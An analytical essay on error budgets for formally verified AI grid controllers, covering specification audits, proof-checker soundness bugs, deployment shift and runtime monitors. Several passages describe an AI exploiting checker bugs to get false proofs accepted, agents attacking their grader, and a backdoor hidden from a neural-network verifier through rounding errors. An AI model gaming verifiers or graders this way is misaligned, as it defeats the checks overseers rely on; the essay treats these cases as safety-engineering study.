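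Suppose there is a 10% chance that the grid's specification has a serious gap, and an audit finds 90% of such gaps. After one clean audit, the chance falls to 1.1%. Four clean audits would reduce it to about 1.1 × 10^-5, which fits the specification's share of the error budget, but only if each auditor has a 90% chance of finding a gap the others missed. Four power engineers who have never met a ventilator patient are likely to miss the same gaps, so their audits provide closer to the assurance of one audit than of four independent ones.

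Experts also disagree about what counts as a defect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked reviewers whether AI translations of mathematical statements into Lean kept the original meaning. Any two reviewers agreed on only 70–75% of the 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected. The majority accepted 12 of the 69 as faithful, but checks in Lean later confirmed that at least two of those 12 were wrong.

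The natural way to measure an auditor's detection rate is to plant defects. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal version in one of four languages. Some formal versions are faithful and others have a defect, such as a changed number or a weakened condition. A third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, so an auditor can't succeed just by noticing edits.

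The AI auditor works in two steps. One model translates the formal version back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. Hiding the requirement from the first model prevents it from biasing the translation. Averaged over faithful and defective pairs, the auditor was right in 88–93% of cases, compared with 83–89% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal version and had the same list of hints.

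For a harm bound, though, a missed defect is much worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of missed defects fell from 7.7% to 5.5% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but rose from 4.1% to 11.6% in Lean. A cautious grid operator might reasonably prefer the single model for Lean despite its false alarms.

### How often formal versions are wrong

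Verification does not detect these defects. All 182 defective Dafny examples in Amster and colleagues' test pass the verifier. Several other groups have therefore measured how often AI-written specifications or statements differ from their source.

Four of the studies in the table below concern programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) covers AI-written programs with proofs, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that also writes its own specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents problems from programming contests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models programs that might be faulty. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that translates students' proofs into Lean.

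| Study | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Five successful outputs for each language and data source | Manual inspection | About 9% of specifications too weak, another 15% badly translated |
| *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* | 189 programming problems | Comparison with manually curated specifications | 2.6% wrong |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | Hidden tests, including cases that people devised to break faulty programs | 22% failed for the best model, 42–49% for two other leading models |
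| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agent | 227 statements from university textbooks | Two AI judges, then three human reviewers for every rejection | At least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | The same 227 statements | One AI judge, then two AI reviewers for every rejection | At least 0.5% and 1.4% wrong |
| *LeanSide* | 1,155 steps in students' proofs | Experts | 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect steps mistranslated |
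| Wang and colleagues | 903 faulty C programs, three models | Test runs, compared with human analysis of 150 specifications | About 75% of programs got no specification confirmed as faithful |

The rates range from under 1% to 75%, partly because the studies count different things. The 75% overstates the danger, because a wrong specification usually makes verification fail, and then nobody deploys the program. The dangerous result is a faulty program that passes, which happened for 4% of the programs with GPT-5.5 and 8–9% with the two other models. In more than half of these cases, the model had read the faulty code and written a specification that described what the code did. Asking the models to work out the requirement before looking at the code raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts.

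Tests can show that a specification is too permissive only if they check that it rejects invalid cases. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models Agarwal and colleagues tested, passed 77% of the tasks when the tests checked only that its specifications accepted everything valid, and 58% when the tests also checked that the specifications rejected anything invalid.

Testing a specification on concrete cases also finds errors that a reader overlooks. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. Random tests in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* caught two of the seven errors that an AI judge had missed. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that simple test cases exposed weak specifications even where the program had passed verification. Grid engineers could check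 that the specification rejects every past incident in which somebody died. That would catch many wrongly formalised harms, but only those that have happened before.

### From an error rate to one specification

The lowest rate in the table, about 1%, would be the wrong figure to use as the probability of a specification gap, for reasons other than its being 500 times the specification's share of the error budget.

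All these studies compare a formal text with a written source, so they measure only wrong formalisation. If the engineers' English document also permits four-hour cuts, a perfect translation permits the ventilator death. An AI that made no translation errors would not reduce the omitted or disputed harms.

The mistranslation rate also depends on what people ask the AI to translate. In *LeanSide*, mistranslation was about ten times as common for incorrect steps as for correct ones. A frequent cause was that Lean rejected a student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it without flagging the change. Requirements for a new kind of grid controller will also contain mistakes and ambiguities, and nobody knows whether their mistranslation rate will be closer to that of the correct steps or the incorrect ones. Textbook theorems are probably easier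 to translate, and Zhang and colleagues note that the newer models may have seen the theorems they used during training.

An error count also gives every error the same weight. If a specification has 200 rules and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 87%. Many such errors would be harmless or would make a rule too strict. But one error might permit a national blackout, and an optimising controller is more likely than a random test to find it. So the probability of a death could be far below or far above the error rate per rule.

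Better benchmarks won't measure error rates as low as 2 × 10^-5 either, because the judges make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% are. At the grid's share of 2 × 10^-5, the same formula gives one real error in about 5,600 rejections, and experts who disagree on a quarter of cases could not reliably pick it out. The effect is already visible in the two newest models, where the reviewers classified only four of 54 rejections as translation errors.

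### Can a specification capture what people mean?

Some critics think that no amount of checking will help, because a formal specification can't capture what people mean by safety. Ammann discusses this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, along with a related one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because a proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible".

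Ammann replies that the specification only has to define which states the system may enter in one context, not capture human values, and that engineers can specify useful performance separately. She thinks this is feasible for electrical grids but not for chatbots, because language is too open a domain. She adds that most approaches to AI safety have the same gap between intent and specification, and that many different people can at least inspect a formal specification.

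She also describes a design that doesn't need a complete definition of safety. An advanced controller runs alongside a simpler backup, and the verifier checks only that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover. This is a sensible protection against a collapse of the whole grid, but it doesn't protect the man on the ventilator. A district that has been without power for three hours is easy to reconnect, so the verifier would allow the outage.

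For the grid, the reply is mostly right. Engineers have long experience of how power cuts hurt people, and a rule against disconnecting districts prevents most of that harm without any theory of human values. But Dietterich's point still applies to the budget, because although there are good reasons to think a narrow specification leaves only a small gap, none of them supports a figure such as 2 × 10^-5.

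Part of the narrowness also comes from the example's definition of harm, which counts only deaths from a loss of supply. If the controller maintains supply by running expensive power plants, and someone who can't afford the higher bills dies of cold, that death falls outside the harm bound and so is not a specification gap. The bound can therefore be correct even when the controller causes deaths of this kind.

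## Verifier unsoundness

Even a good specification doesn't protect people if the controller violates it more often than the certificate states. Staying within the verifier's share of the error budget, 2 × 10^-5, requires 99.998% confidence that the certificate is correct. Whether the controller violates the specification with probability at most p inside the model is a purely mathematical question with a definite answer.

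### What the certificate rests on

Suppose an AI writes the grid proof in Lean. A core program called the kernel checks every step, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes Lean proofs as trustworthy if the kernel is correct. A regulator who accepts the certificate also relies on the axioms of the logic, on the compiler and hardware that run the kernel, and on the installed controller matching the verified one.

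If the axioms contradict each other, the logic proves every statement, including that p is zero. Safety claims require less of the logic than much of mathematics does. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that for a claim that no run of a program ever breaks a rule, the logic only has to be consistent (free of contradictions). If the claim were false, some finite run would break the rule. Tracing that run step by step would give a proof in the logic that the rule fails, so the logic would be inconsistent if it also proved that the rule always holds. The same reasoning works for a grid model with finitely many states and rational probabilities, where a finite calculation would refute a p that is too low.

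Few logicians doubt the core logics of the main proof assistants, but libraries add their own axioms. *critical-bugs.md* is the developers' list of serious bugs in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. It includes a library axiom about real numbers that contradicted an optional setting of the logic, and an incorrect specification of a floating-point comparison. A proof about a controller is quite likely to use floating-point comparisons.

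Faults beneath the kernel can also make it accept a false proof. Lean can no longer be built with old versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because their bugs could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. Users can enlarge the trusted code further with the native_decide command, which settles a claim by compiling and running a program. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, the proof then depends on the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows. Users would be tempted to use the command for a grid proof because it involves arithmetic over 8,760 hours.

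Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a low-level function for cutting up text, not a fault in the kernel. The developers later fixed a mismatch between the function's logical model and the code that runs.

Engineers can remove much of the need to trust a verifier, but this takes considerable effort. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes a proof that Milawa, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 2,000 lines, is sound down to the machine code that runs it. The guarantee still depends on the processor working as its manual describes.

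The certificate must also be about the right controller. Ammann's thesis notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the operator installed the verified file, but not that the software beneath it works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes feeding unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data compression program. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. In the grid budget, a mismatch between the verified controller and the running one counts as world-model error, like rounding in the controller's computer. A theorem that states the wrong requirement counts toward the specification gap.

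### Why an untrusted AI can search for proofs

Finding a proof can take weeks of search, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows the rules. Ammann's thesis gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system settles. If such a function exists, the system is stable. An AI can train a neural network to find one for a power-grid controller, and a checker then confirms that the number always falls.

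If the prover, the AI program that searches for proofs, makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof. This delays the operator but doesn't make the system less safe, so the budget needs a term for the checker's errors but not for the prover's. The checker can be much smaller than the prover.

This argument requires the checker to be right about every file the AI might submit. Coq's developers rate one bug from 2008 as improbable "by chance". That is reassuring when a mathematician is trying to prove a true theorem, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted has an incentive to find the bug deliberately. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's apply? command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checks in any reward used for training. *Safety Is Π₁* reports that in July 2026, AI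 agents in an evaluation attacked the program that graded them before attacking anything else.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Dalrymple and colleagues accept three kinds of guarantee from the verifier: a proof that the system meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Each kind needs a different entry in the error budget.

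With a proof, the only doubt is whether the checker accepted something false. A sound bound from random simulation adds a confidence parameter δ, which can be very small here because simulated years take little compute. To support p ≤ 2 × 10^-5 with δ = 10^-5, the verifier needs about 576,000 simulated years without a violation, and each further tenfold cut in δ takes another 115,000. That δ uses half of the verifier's share, leaving the other half for bugs. Random simulation only works if the model gives every event a probability. If the model only lists what could happen, random runs may miss the worst case, so the verifier has to cover all the cases by proof.

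An estimate that converges in the limit may come with no δ. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, explores possible years by repeatedly making small random changes to one of them. Suppose ordinary years contribute 10^-6 to the probability of a violation, and years with two severe storms in a row contribute 5 × 10^-5. If the search hasn't reached any double-storm years when the engineers stop it, the estimate settles near 10^-6 and looks stable, although the true p is 51 times higher. This can happen even when the convergence theorem is true and the software has no bugs, so the budget needs a separate entry for the error that remains when the computation stops. The engineers can't put a number on that entry unless they can prove how fast the estimate converges.

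### Bugs in proof assistants

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a false statement. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody had ever reported one in the Lean 3 kernel, but developers introduced some into Lean 4 while adding features for speed.

In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs within 54 days. The first fix came in version 4.32.1 on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The second followed on 28 July. The release notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list both bugs again, along with three new ones and one possible bug. Two of those five confirmed bugs could get past comparator, the tool that the project recommends for checking untrusted proofs. On 14 September, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, all of which OpenAI's internal models had found.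 One of these, a counter overflow that could corrupt the kernel's data, required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

Coq's list of critical bugs has 56 entries for versions 8.0 (2004) to 8.20 (2024). Of these, 49 are fixed, six are unfixed and one was probably never exploitable. Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the parts that evaluate expressions, including the fast evaluators, which is consistent with what happened with features added to Lean for speed.

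Public vulnerability databases list at least four further bugs in Rocq. Three concern the guard checker, which is supposed to reject recursive definitions that never finish. If it accepts one, a user may be able to prove that a number equals its own successor, and from that prove anything else. NVD and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72705* describe two of these bugs, and OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes the third. The fourth, in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, leaves a consistency check off while the system reports it as on. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions shows nothing unusual, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the problem. The August database entry gives no fix, but Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) records an update in October.

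### Bugs in solvers and neural-network verifiers

Many verifiers rely on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. To check a grid controller, the verifier uses the solver to search for values that would cause a violation. If the solver wrongly finds that none exist, the verifier reports that the controller is safe.

In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su tested two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, by combining formulas whose answers they already knew. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which affected soundness. Developers still find such bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces one in CVC4's successor to a misplaced overflow check. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. The best remedy is to have the solver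 output its reasoning as a certificate that a small checker can verify, so that the solver can be treated as another untrusted prover.

Neural-network verifiers can also be unsound because they often analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Standard double-precision numbers keep 53 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again, and subtracting 2^53 then leaves 0. Subtracting 2^53 before adding 1 gives 1. A network with very large weights can therefore produce different outputs depending on the order of its additions.

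Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was supposed to find every violation. Tiny random changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible. In the main experiment of *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard took an already trained network and, without planting anything in it, searched for inputs that broke the verifier's guarantees. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding exactly or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

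An unsound verifier is hard to notice on difficult problems because nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench (Zhou et al., 2024) therefore tests verifiers on networks trained to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks don't find. Any verifier that declares such a network safe must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. Grid engineers could run the same kind of test with controllers they know are unsafe. But passing 100 such tests would only show, at 95% confidence, that the verifier accepts fewer than about 3% of similar unsafe controllers.

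### Does a bug history give a probability?

The count of eight Lean bugs measures discoveries, not false certificates. Most of the increase in 2026 probably came from better bug-finding tools rather than a worse kernel. Bugs can also stay hidden for years. In Coq, one change on 23 May 2006 introduced two soundness bugs, which the developers fixed in October 2011 and January 2014.

Today's kernels almost certainly contain undiscovered bugs too, but a bug results in a false certificate only if the proof relies on it and the claim is untrue.

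Estimating how often a verifier accepts false certificates requires counting the certificates it accepted and the false ones among them. Suppose someone rechecked a million accepted theorems by other means and found none false. The upper limit on the rate of false certificates would be 3 × 10^-6 at 95% confidence, well below the verifier's share of the error budget before allowing for the 5% doubt. But if most of those proofs came from people trying to prove true theorems, the result would be poor evidence about an AI trained to get proofs accepted. Lean's developers say that the three September bugs need deliberately constructed input and don't threaten people who check only their own code.

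Suppose there is a 90% chance that an exploitable bug remains and, if one does, a 1% chance that the AI fails to find a real proof and submits a false one that exploits the bug. The chance of a false certificate is then 0.009, or 450 times the verifier's share of the error budget. This figure and the rate from past theorems could both be correct for the same kernel, because the probability depends on who is submitting proofs.

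Unlike a demand model, a certificate has the advantage that anyone can recheck the same file. After each kernel repair, the operator can rerun the grid proof overnight. If the proof still passes, it did not depend on the bug just repaired. Confidence in an old certificate can therefore rise as people find more bugs in the program that first accepted it, although no formula converts ten successful reruns into 99.998% confidence.

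### A second checker that may be perfect

Checking the certificate with a second, separately written program is an obvious precaution, but it lowers the error rate only to the extent that the two programs fail on different certificates. Suppose each program wrongly accepts one false certificate in 1,000. Both will accept the same false certificate one time in a million if their errors are independent, but still one time in 1,000 if they fail on exactly the same certificates.

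Littlewood and Rushby found a better quantity to multiply in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). They considered safety systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex, so engineers assume that it has faults and estimate p_A, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all. For B, they estimate p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, and not how often it fails. Then:

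P(both fail) = P(both fail | B imperfect) × p_B ≤ P(A fails | B imperfect) × p_B = p_A × p_B

The first step holds because a perfect channel never fails. The second holds under the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last holds because whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, not about the demand, so once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on a given demand. The argument doesn't assume that the two channels fail independently.

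For the grid, A could be Lean's official kernel and B a much simpler checker. Each certificate is a demand, and accepting a false one is a failure. If p_A is 10^-3 and p_B is 10^-2, the bound is 10^-5, half of the verifier's share. Being 99% confident that a short program has no soundness bugs is still a strong claim, but an expert could at least argue for it.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. For example, if the logic is inconsistent, both checkers are useless. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, C, the probability of a common flaw that makes both checkers certain to fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B, where p_A and p_B are the best estimates assuming no such flaw. With C = 10^-5, the total is just within the 2 × 10^-5 share. With C = 10^-3, it is about 50 times too large, and even a perfect record for each checker would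 hardly reduce it.

Lean's recent bugs provide some evidence about flaws that different proof checkers share. Besides the official kernel, Lean has nanoda, a checker written in Rust, and lean4lean, a checker written in Lean with a partial proof of its own correctness.

| Bug in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a type definition (July) | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the false proof through another | Had the same bug |
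| Cached results that depended on the order of queries (September) | Rejected both false proofs | Not stated in the release notes |
| Missing check on certain propositions (September) | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime (September) | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Separate authorship helps, but the programs are less independent than they look. Lean4lean had the July bug because its code for handling type definitions was ported from the official code.

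The July bug also shows how the multiplication can fail. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says both Lean and nanoda had accepted it. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted on skybrian-links, says the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel never inspected one expression, and in that position the proof put something that a week-old version of nanoda would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

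Littlewood and Rushby's last step assumes that the input doesn't depend on B's flaws. An AI that can read both programs may submit a false proof because it has found a flaw in each, so p_A no longer limits how often A fails when B is imperfect. The chance that both programs accept a false proof is then bounded only by p_B, since no input can fool a perfect checker. With p_B = 0.01, this bound is 500 times the verifier's share of the error budget.

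The operator can recover some of the lost factor by controlling what the AI knows. The latest version of nanoda already contained the fix when Kumar published the false disproof, and Lean's developers advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to keep both programs up to date. A checker written after the AI has submitted its certificate would be better, because the AI could not have read its code and tailored the proof to its bugs.

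## Deployment shift

A certificate that is correct when the operator installs the controller can stop applying a few months later. Deployment shift stays within its share of the error budget only if the chance that conditions leave the declared range before any harm occurs is at most 2 × 10^-5 for the year. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect a much higher figure. In a footnote, they argue that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that shift will happen. On the grid, for example, millions of households might let AI agents schedule their car charging, and the agents might all choose the same cheap hour, producing an evening unlike any in past records.

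If shift is nearly certain, the last term of the sum is close to 1 and the harm bound is useless. The operator can then either declare a range wide enough to include most changes or make sure that leaving the range rarely leads to a death.

### Why an unrestricted shift permits no bound

Suppose violations occur in the world model exactly when two severe storms hit in the same week, which happens in one year in 50,000, so the certified p is 2 × 10^-5. If the new conditions can be anything, they could include a climate where this happens every winter, and the probability of a violation would be 1. A smaller p wouldn't help unless the controller prevents violations in every possible year, however unlikely.

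Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) make the same point about forecasts in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. If the next case comes from a distribution that is nothing like past data, no method can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

A useful bound therefore needs a limit on how much conditions can change, which the operator can include in the certificate's declared range. Changes within the limit then increase the in-model risk, and the deployment-shift term covers only the chance that a change exceeds the limit.

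### Adding a distance or multiplying by a ratio

One possible limit is on total variation distance. As with an inaccurate world model, a distance of d between the new and the certified distribution over year-long histories adds at most d to the risk:

new risk ≤ p + d

Another is on the density ratio, which compares the two distributions history by history. If no history is more than r times as likely as before, the same is true of all the histories with a violation taken together:

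new risk ≤ r × p

The two bounds can differ greatly for the same change. Suppose very cold winters go from 10% of years to 11%, while cold years and other years are each otherwise unchanged. The distance is 0.01, so the first bound rises from 2 × 10^-5 to about 0.01, a hundred times the whole harm bound. The density ratio is 1.1 for cold years and slightly below 1 for the rest, so the second bound rises only to 2.2 × 10^-5. The first bound is much higher because it allows for a violation in every one of the extra cold years.

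A better controller also helps more under the second limit, because reducing p does not reduce d. If engineers reduce p to 10^-5, every dangerous history can become twice as frequent and the grid will still be within the in-model share of 2 × 10^-5.

The density ratio is infinite if something that had zero probability becomes possible, such as 21 GW of rooftop solar in a model that stops at 20 GW. A limit on the ratio in each hour also compounds over the year. An hourly ratio of 1.001 allows a yearly ratio of about 6,300, and keeping the yearly ratio below 2 requires an hourly ratio below about 1.00008.

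Grid records can't establish r either, because r matters most for histories that almost never occur. If weeks with two severe storms became ten times as common, they would still happen in only one year in 5,000, so ten years of records would almost certainly contain none, before or after the change. The evidence for r would have to come from climate science.

### Conformal prediction when the data drift

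Conformal prediction gives any forecasting program a guaranteed error rate. For a program that forecasts evening demand, engineers sort its errors on past evenings by size and choose a margin that covers slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of them. The next evening's demand then falls within that margin of the forecast with probability at least 1 − α. This requires the evenings to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, so the guarantee does not cover data that drift over time.

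Barber and colleagues calculate how much of the guarantee survives. The engineers give each past evening a fixed weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for evenings they expect to resemble the next one. If the evenings are independent, then:

P(demand falls outside the margin) ≤ α + 2 × Σ w_i d_i

Here d_i is the total variation distance between evening i and the next evening, and w_i is evening i's weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. Old evenings that no longer resemble the present add little to the loss if their weights are small. A simple choice is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each evening further back. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per evening, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changed abruptly k evenings ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρ^k.

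The method works well at ordinary error rates. Barber and colleagues tested it with a 90% coverage target on two and a half years of Australian data from the 1990s, predicting how much electricity flowed between New South Wales and Victoria. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes, with most of the shortfall in the middle of the period, when the flows were noisier. With ρ = 0.99, coverage was 89.0%, or 89.3% when the forecasting model also favoured recent data. The intervals in that last version were slightly narrower than the ordinary ones. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

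A grid budget needs far smaller error rates. With ρ = 0.99, limiting the loss to 2 × 10^-5 requires drift of no more than 10^-7 per evening or, after an abrupt shift, nearly three years without further change. The method assigns a weight of about 1% to the next evening's unknown error, which it treats as infinite, so it can't give a finite margin for any α below 1%. Equal weights over ten years of evenings would lower the minimum α only to about 0.00027 per evening, and old data would count as much as new.

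Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive loss can be large compared with a very small α. They also derive a multiplicative bound, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the data are contaminated.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) extends the approach, proving that a shift of total variation distance d raises the guaranteed error rate from α to α + d. A guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ for the engineers' particular calibration data adds a further term to that rate, √(log(2/δ)/(2c)), where c is the number of calibration examples. With δ = 10^-5, reducing that term to 2 × 10^-5 would take about 15 billion examples.

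A wider margin can also compensate for a shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that the shift moves every outcome by at most η, and adds η to the margin. If forecast errors on the grid grow by at most 0.3 GW, another 0.3 GW of reserve preserves the original error rate. A wider margin is much easier to accommodate than an increase in risk, but the 0.3 GW limit has to hold on the worst evening as well as the average one. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) uses the average distance outcomes move, rather than the maximum, so it also needs a limit on how densely the errors can cluster, for the same reason as in the tripping power line example.

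### When the controller causes the shift

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. This record is evidence of a low failure rate only while other drivers behave as they did during those miles, and they may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

A system can also change its own data by moving through the world differently. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, studied this closed-loop shift in a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs it detects, and a planner chooses a route around the boxes. If engineers record the network's errors along the robot's usual routes and enlarge the boxes accordingly, the planner takes different routes. The robot then sees the chairs from unfamiliar angles, and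 the recorded errors no longer represent the errors the network makes. Resizing the boxes using new data would change the routes again.

Dixit and colleagues solved this by calibrating for the worst position in each room. They simulated 400 rooms, with 2,000 positions in each. For every room they found the smallest enlargement of the boxes that enclosed all the visible chairs from every position. They then used conformal prediction to choose an enlargement that would suffice in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence in the calibration data. Since this covers the worst position, the guarantee holds whatever route the planner takes. The boxes grew by 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a baseline that averaged over positions.

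To test the effect of a changed policy, the researchers made the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. The table shows how often the robot, in simulated rooms it had not seen, mistook part of a chair for free space and how often it hit a chair.

| Calibration | Planner | Misdetection | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Original | 54% | 14% |
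| Average over positions | Changed | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | Changed | 2% | 0% |

With the averaged calibration, the new planner made more misdetections but fewer collisions, so the change in error rate didn't predict the change in harm. Dixit and colleagues then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. It stayed safe in 90% of trials with the worst-case calibration, while the baseline hit a chair in half. Three failures in 30 are consistent with the 15% limit, but also with a true failure rate of 24%.

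The worst-case method needs many independent environments, and each room counts as one, however many positions the researchers sample in it. On the grid, the equivalent of a room is a year of weather, demand and equipment failures, and the positions are the states a controller could steer the grid into. A limit of 2 × 10^-5 would require at least 49,999 independent years. The method also assumes that the chairs don't move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so it doesn't cover shifts with other causes.

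A verified world model avoids some closed-loop shift because it calculates the effects of the controller's own commands. If the AI controller leaves batteries emptier overnight than human operators did, the model accounts for the lower charge. Closed-loop shift remains a danger wherever the model relies on records of how people behaved when human operators were in control, such as how drivers responded to prices.

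### What a runtime monitor changes

Handing control to a backup when conditions leave the declared range can shrink the deployment-shift term, but only if a runtime monitor notices the exit. A death after an exit then requires at least one of three events:

- The monitor misses the exit.
- Somebody dies before the monitor detects the exit and the backup takes over.
- The backup takes over but fails to prevent a death.

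If m, b and f are the probabilities of these events given an exit, the union bound gives:

P(exit followed by harm) ≤ P(exit) × (m + b + f)

As in the earlier handover example, m + b + f must be at most 0.002 if the chance of an exit is 1%. If an exit is practically certain, as the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues suggests, the limit is 2 × 10^-5.

A slow change leaves time to act. Suppose the operator learns about new solar panels from a register that is a month behind. The certificate does not bound the risk during that month. If engineers can show that the hourly risk just above 20 GW is at most 100 times the certified average of 2.3 × 10^-9, then b is about 1.6 × 10^-4. An early alarm can reduce this risk further. If capacity never grows by more than 0.5 GW a month and the register is never more than two months behind, an alarm set at 19 GW will sound no later than when capacity passes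 20 GW. In practice, the threshold would be a little lower to allow time for the handover.

The backup has to work in conditions that the main controller's certificate doesn't cover. A backup certified only up to 20 GW would lose its guarantee when the main controller did. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that predict when the model's assumptions will fail, and a backup that meets a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions.

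The probability of a missed exit, m, is difficult to establish by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that m is at most 0.001 requires about 3,000 representative shifts without a miss. Engineers can simulate that many shifts, but only of kinds they have thought of, so the sample may not be representative.

False alarms matter too, because they put the backup in charge when conditions are normal. If the backup is the human control room, this adds almost nothing to the harm counted in the example. If the backup is another program, the verifier has to include that program's own violations in p.

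### The black-box simplex architecture

The design that Ammann describes, with an advanced controller and a simpler backup, is a simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between the two. In the traditional version, engineers must verify the backup (the baseline controller) in advance, which can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking each plan during operation instead. At every step:

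1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely.
3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The decision module carries out the next command in the stored plan.

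Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe, even if both controllers are faulty, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is by induction. The first stored plan is safe, and only a safe plan can replace a stored one.

Tests of the design used simulated F-16s flying towards one another. The baseline controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. A half-foot margin is enough when the aircraft fly in the same simulation used for checking, but real aircraft could break the 1,500-foot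 limit if the model were slightly wrong.

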